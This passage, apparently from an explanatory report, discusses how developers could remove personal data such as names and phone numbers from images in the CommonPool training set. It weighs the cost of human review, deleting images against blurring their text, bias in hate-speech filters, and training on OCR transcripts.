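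Human review is harder to scale. Checking the 3,770 candidate résumés at a minute each would take about 63 hours. The whole pool would have about 3.8 million candidates, which would take one person about 30 years of full-time work. A filter for the full dataset would therefore have to run without a person checking each case, and its mistakes would go uncorrected.

A developer could delete all 3,770 candidates, including the four in five that weren't usable résumés, and lose only 0.03% of the sample. A broader rule that deleted every image in which Presidio found a name would remove about a quarter of the sample.

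Developers can cover the text in an image instead of deleting the image. CommonPool's download software already blurs faces, and text detectors can supply the same kind of coordinates for text. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, blurring all text reduced ImageNet accuracy only slightly. But a model that never sees readable text will learn to read badly, so a developer would want to blur only the passages that a filter flagged, which requires transcribing the text first.

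Filters can also disproportionately remove text by particular groups. *Who's in and who's out?* cites research in which hate-speech detectors were more likely to label text by African Americans as offensive. The same tools would carry that bias over to protest signs, memes and screenshots, and OCR errors would add to it in languages that the software reads poorly. Hong and colleagues cite a finding that removing personal data may lead a model to memorise more of the personal data that remains.

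These objections are weaker when a developer trains a model on OCR transcripts. The developer has already run the OCR, and the transcript is the exact text that the model learns to produce. If the software misreads a phone number, the model learns the misread version from the transcript, and a filter would check that same version. The developer would still need a good filter for each language, but that is true of any plain text.
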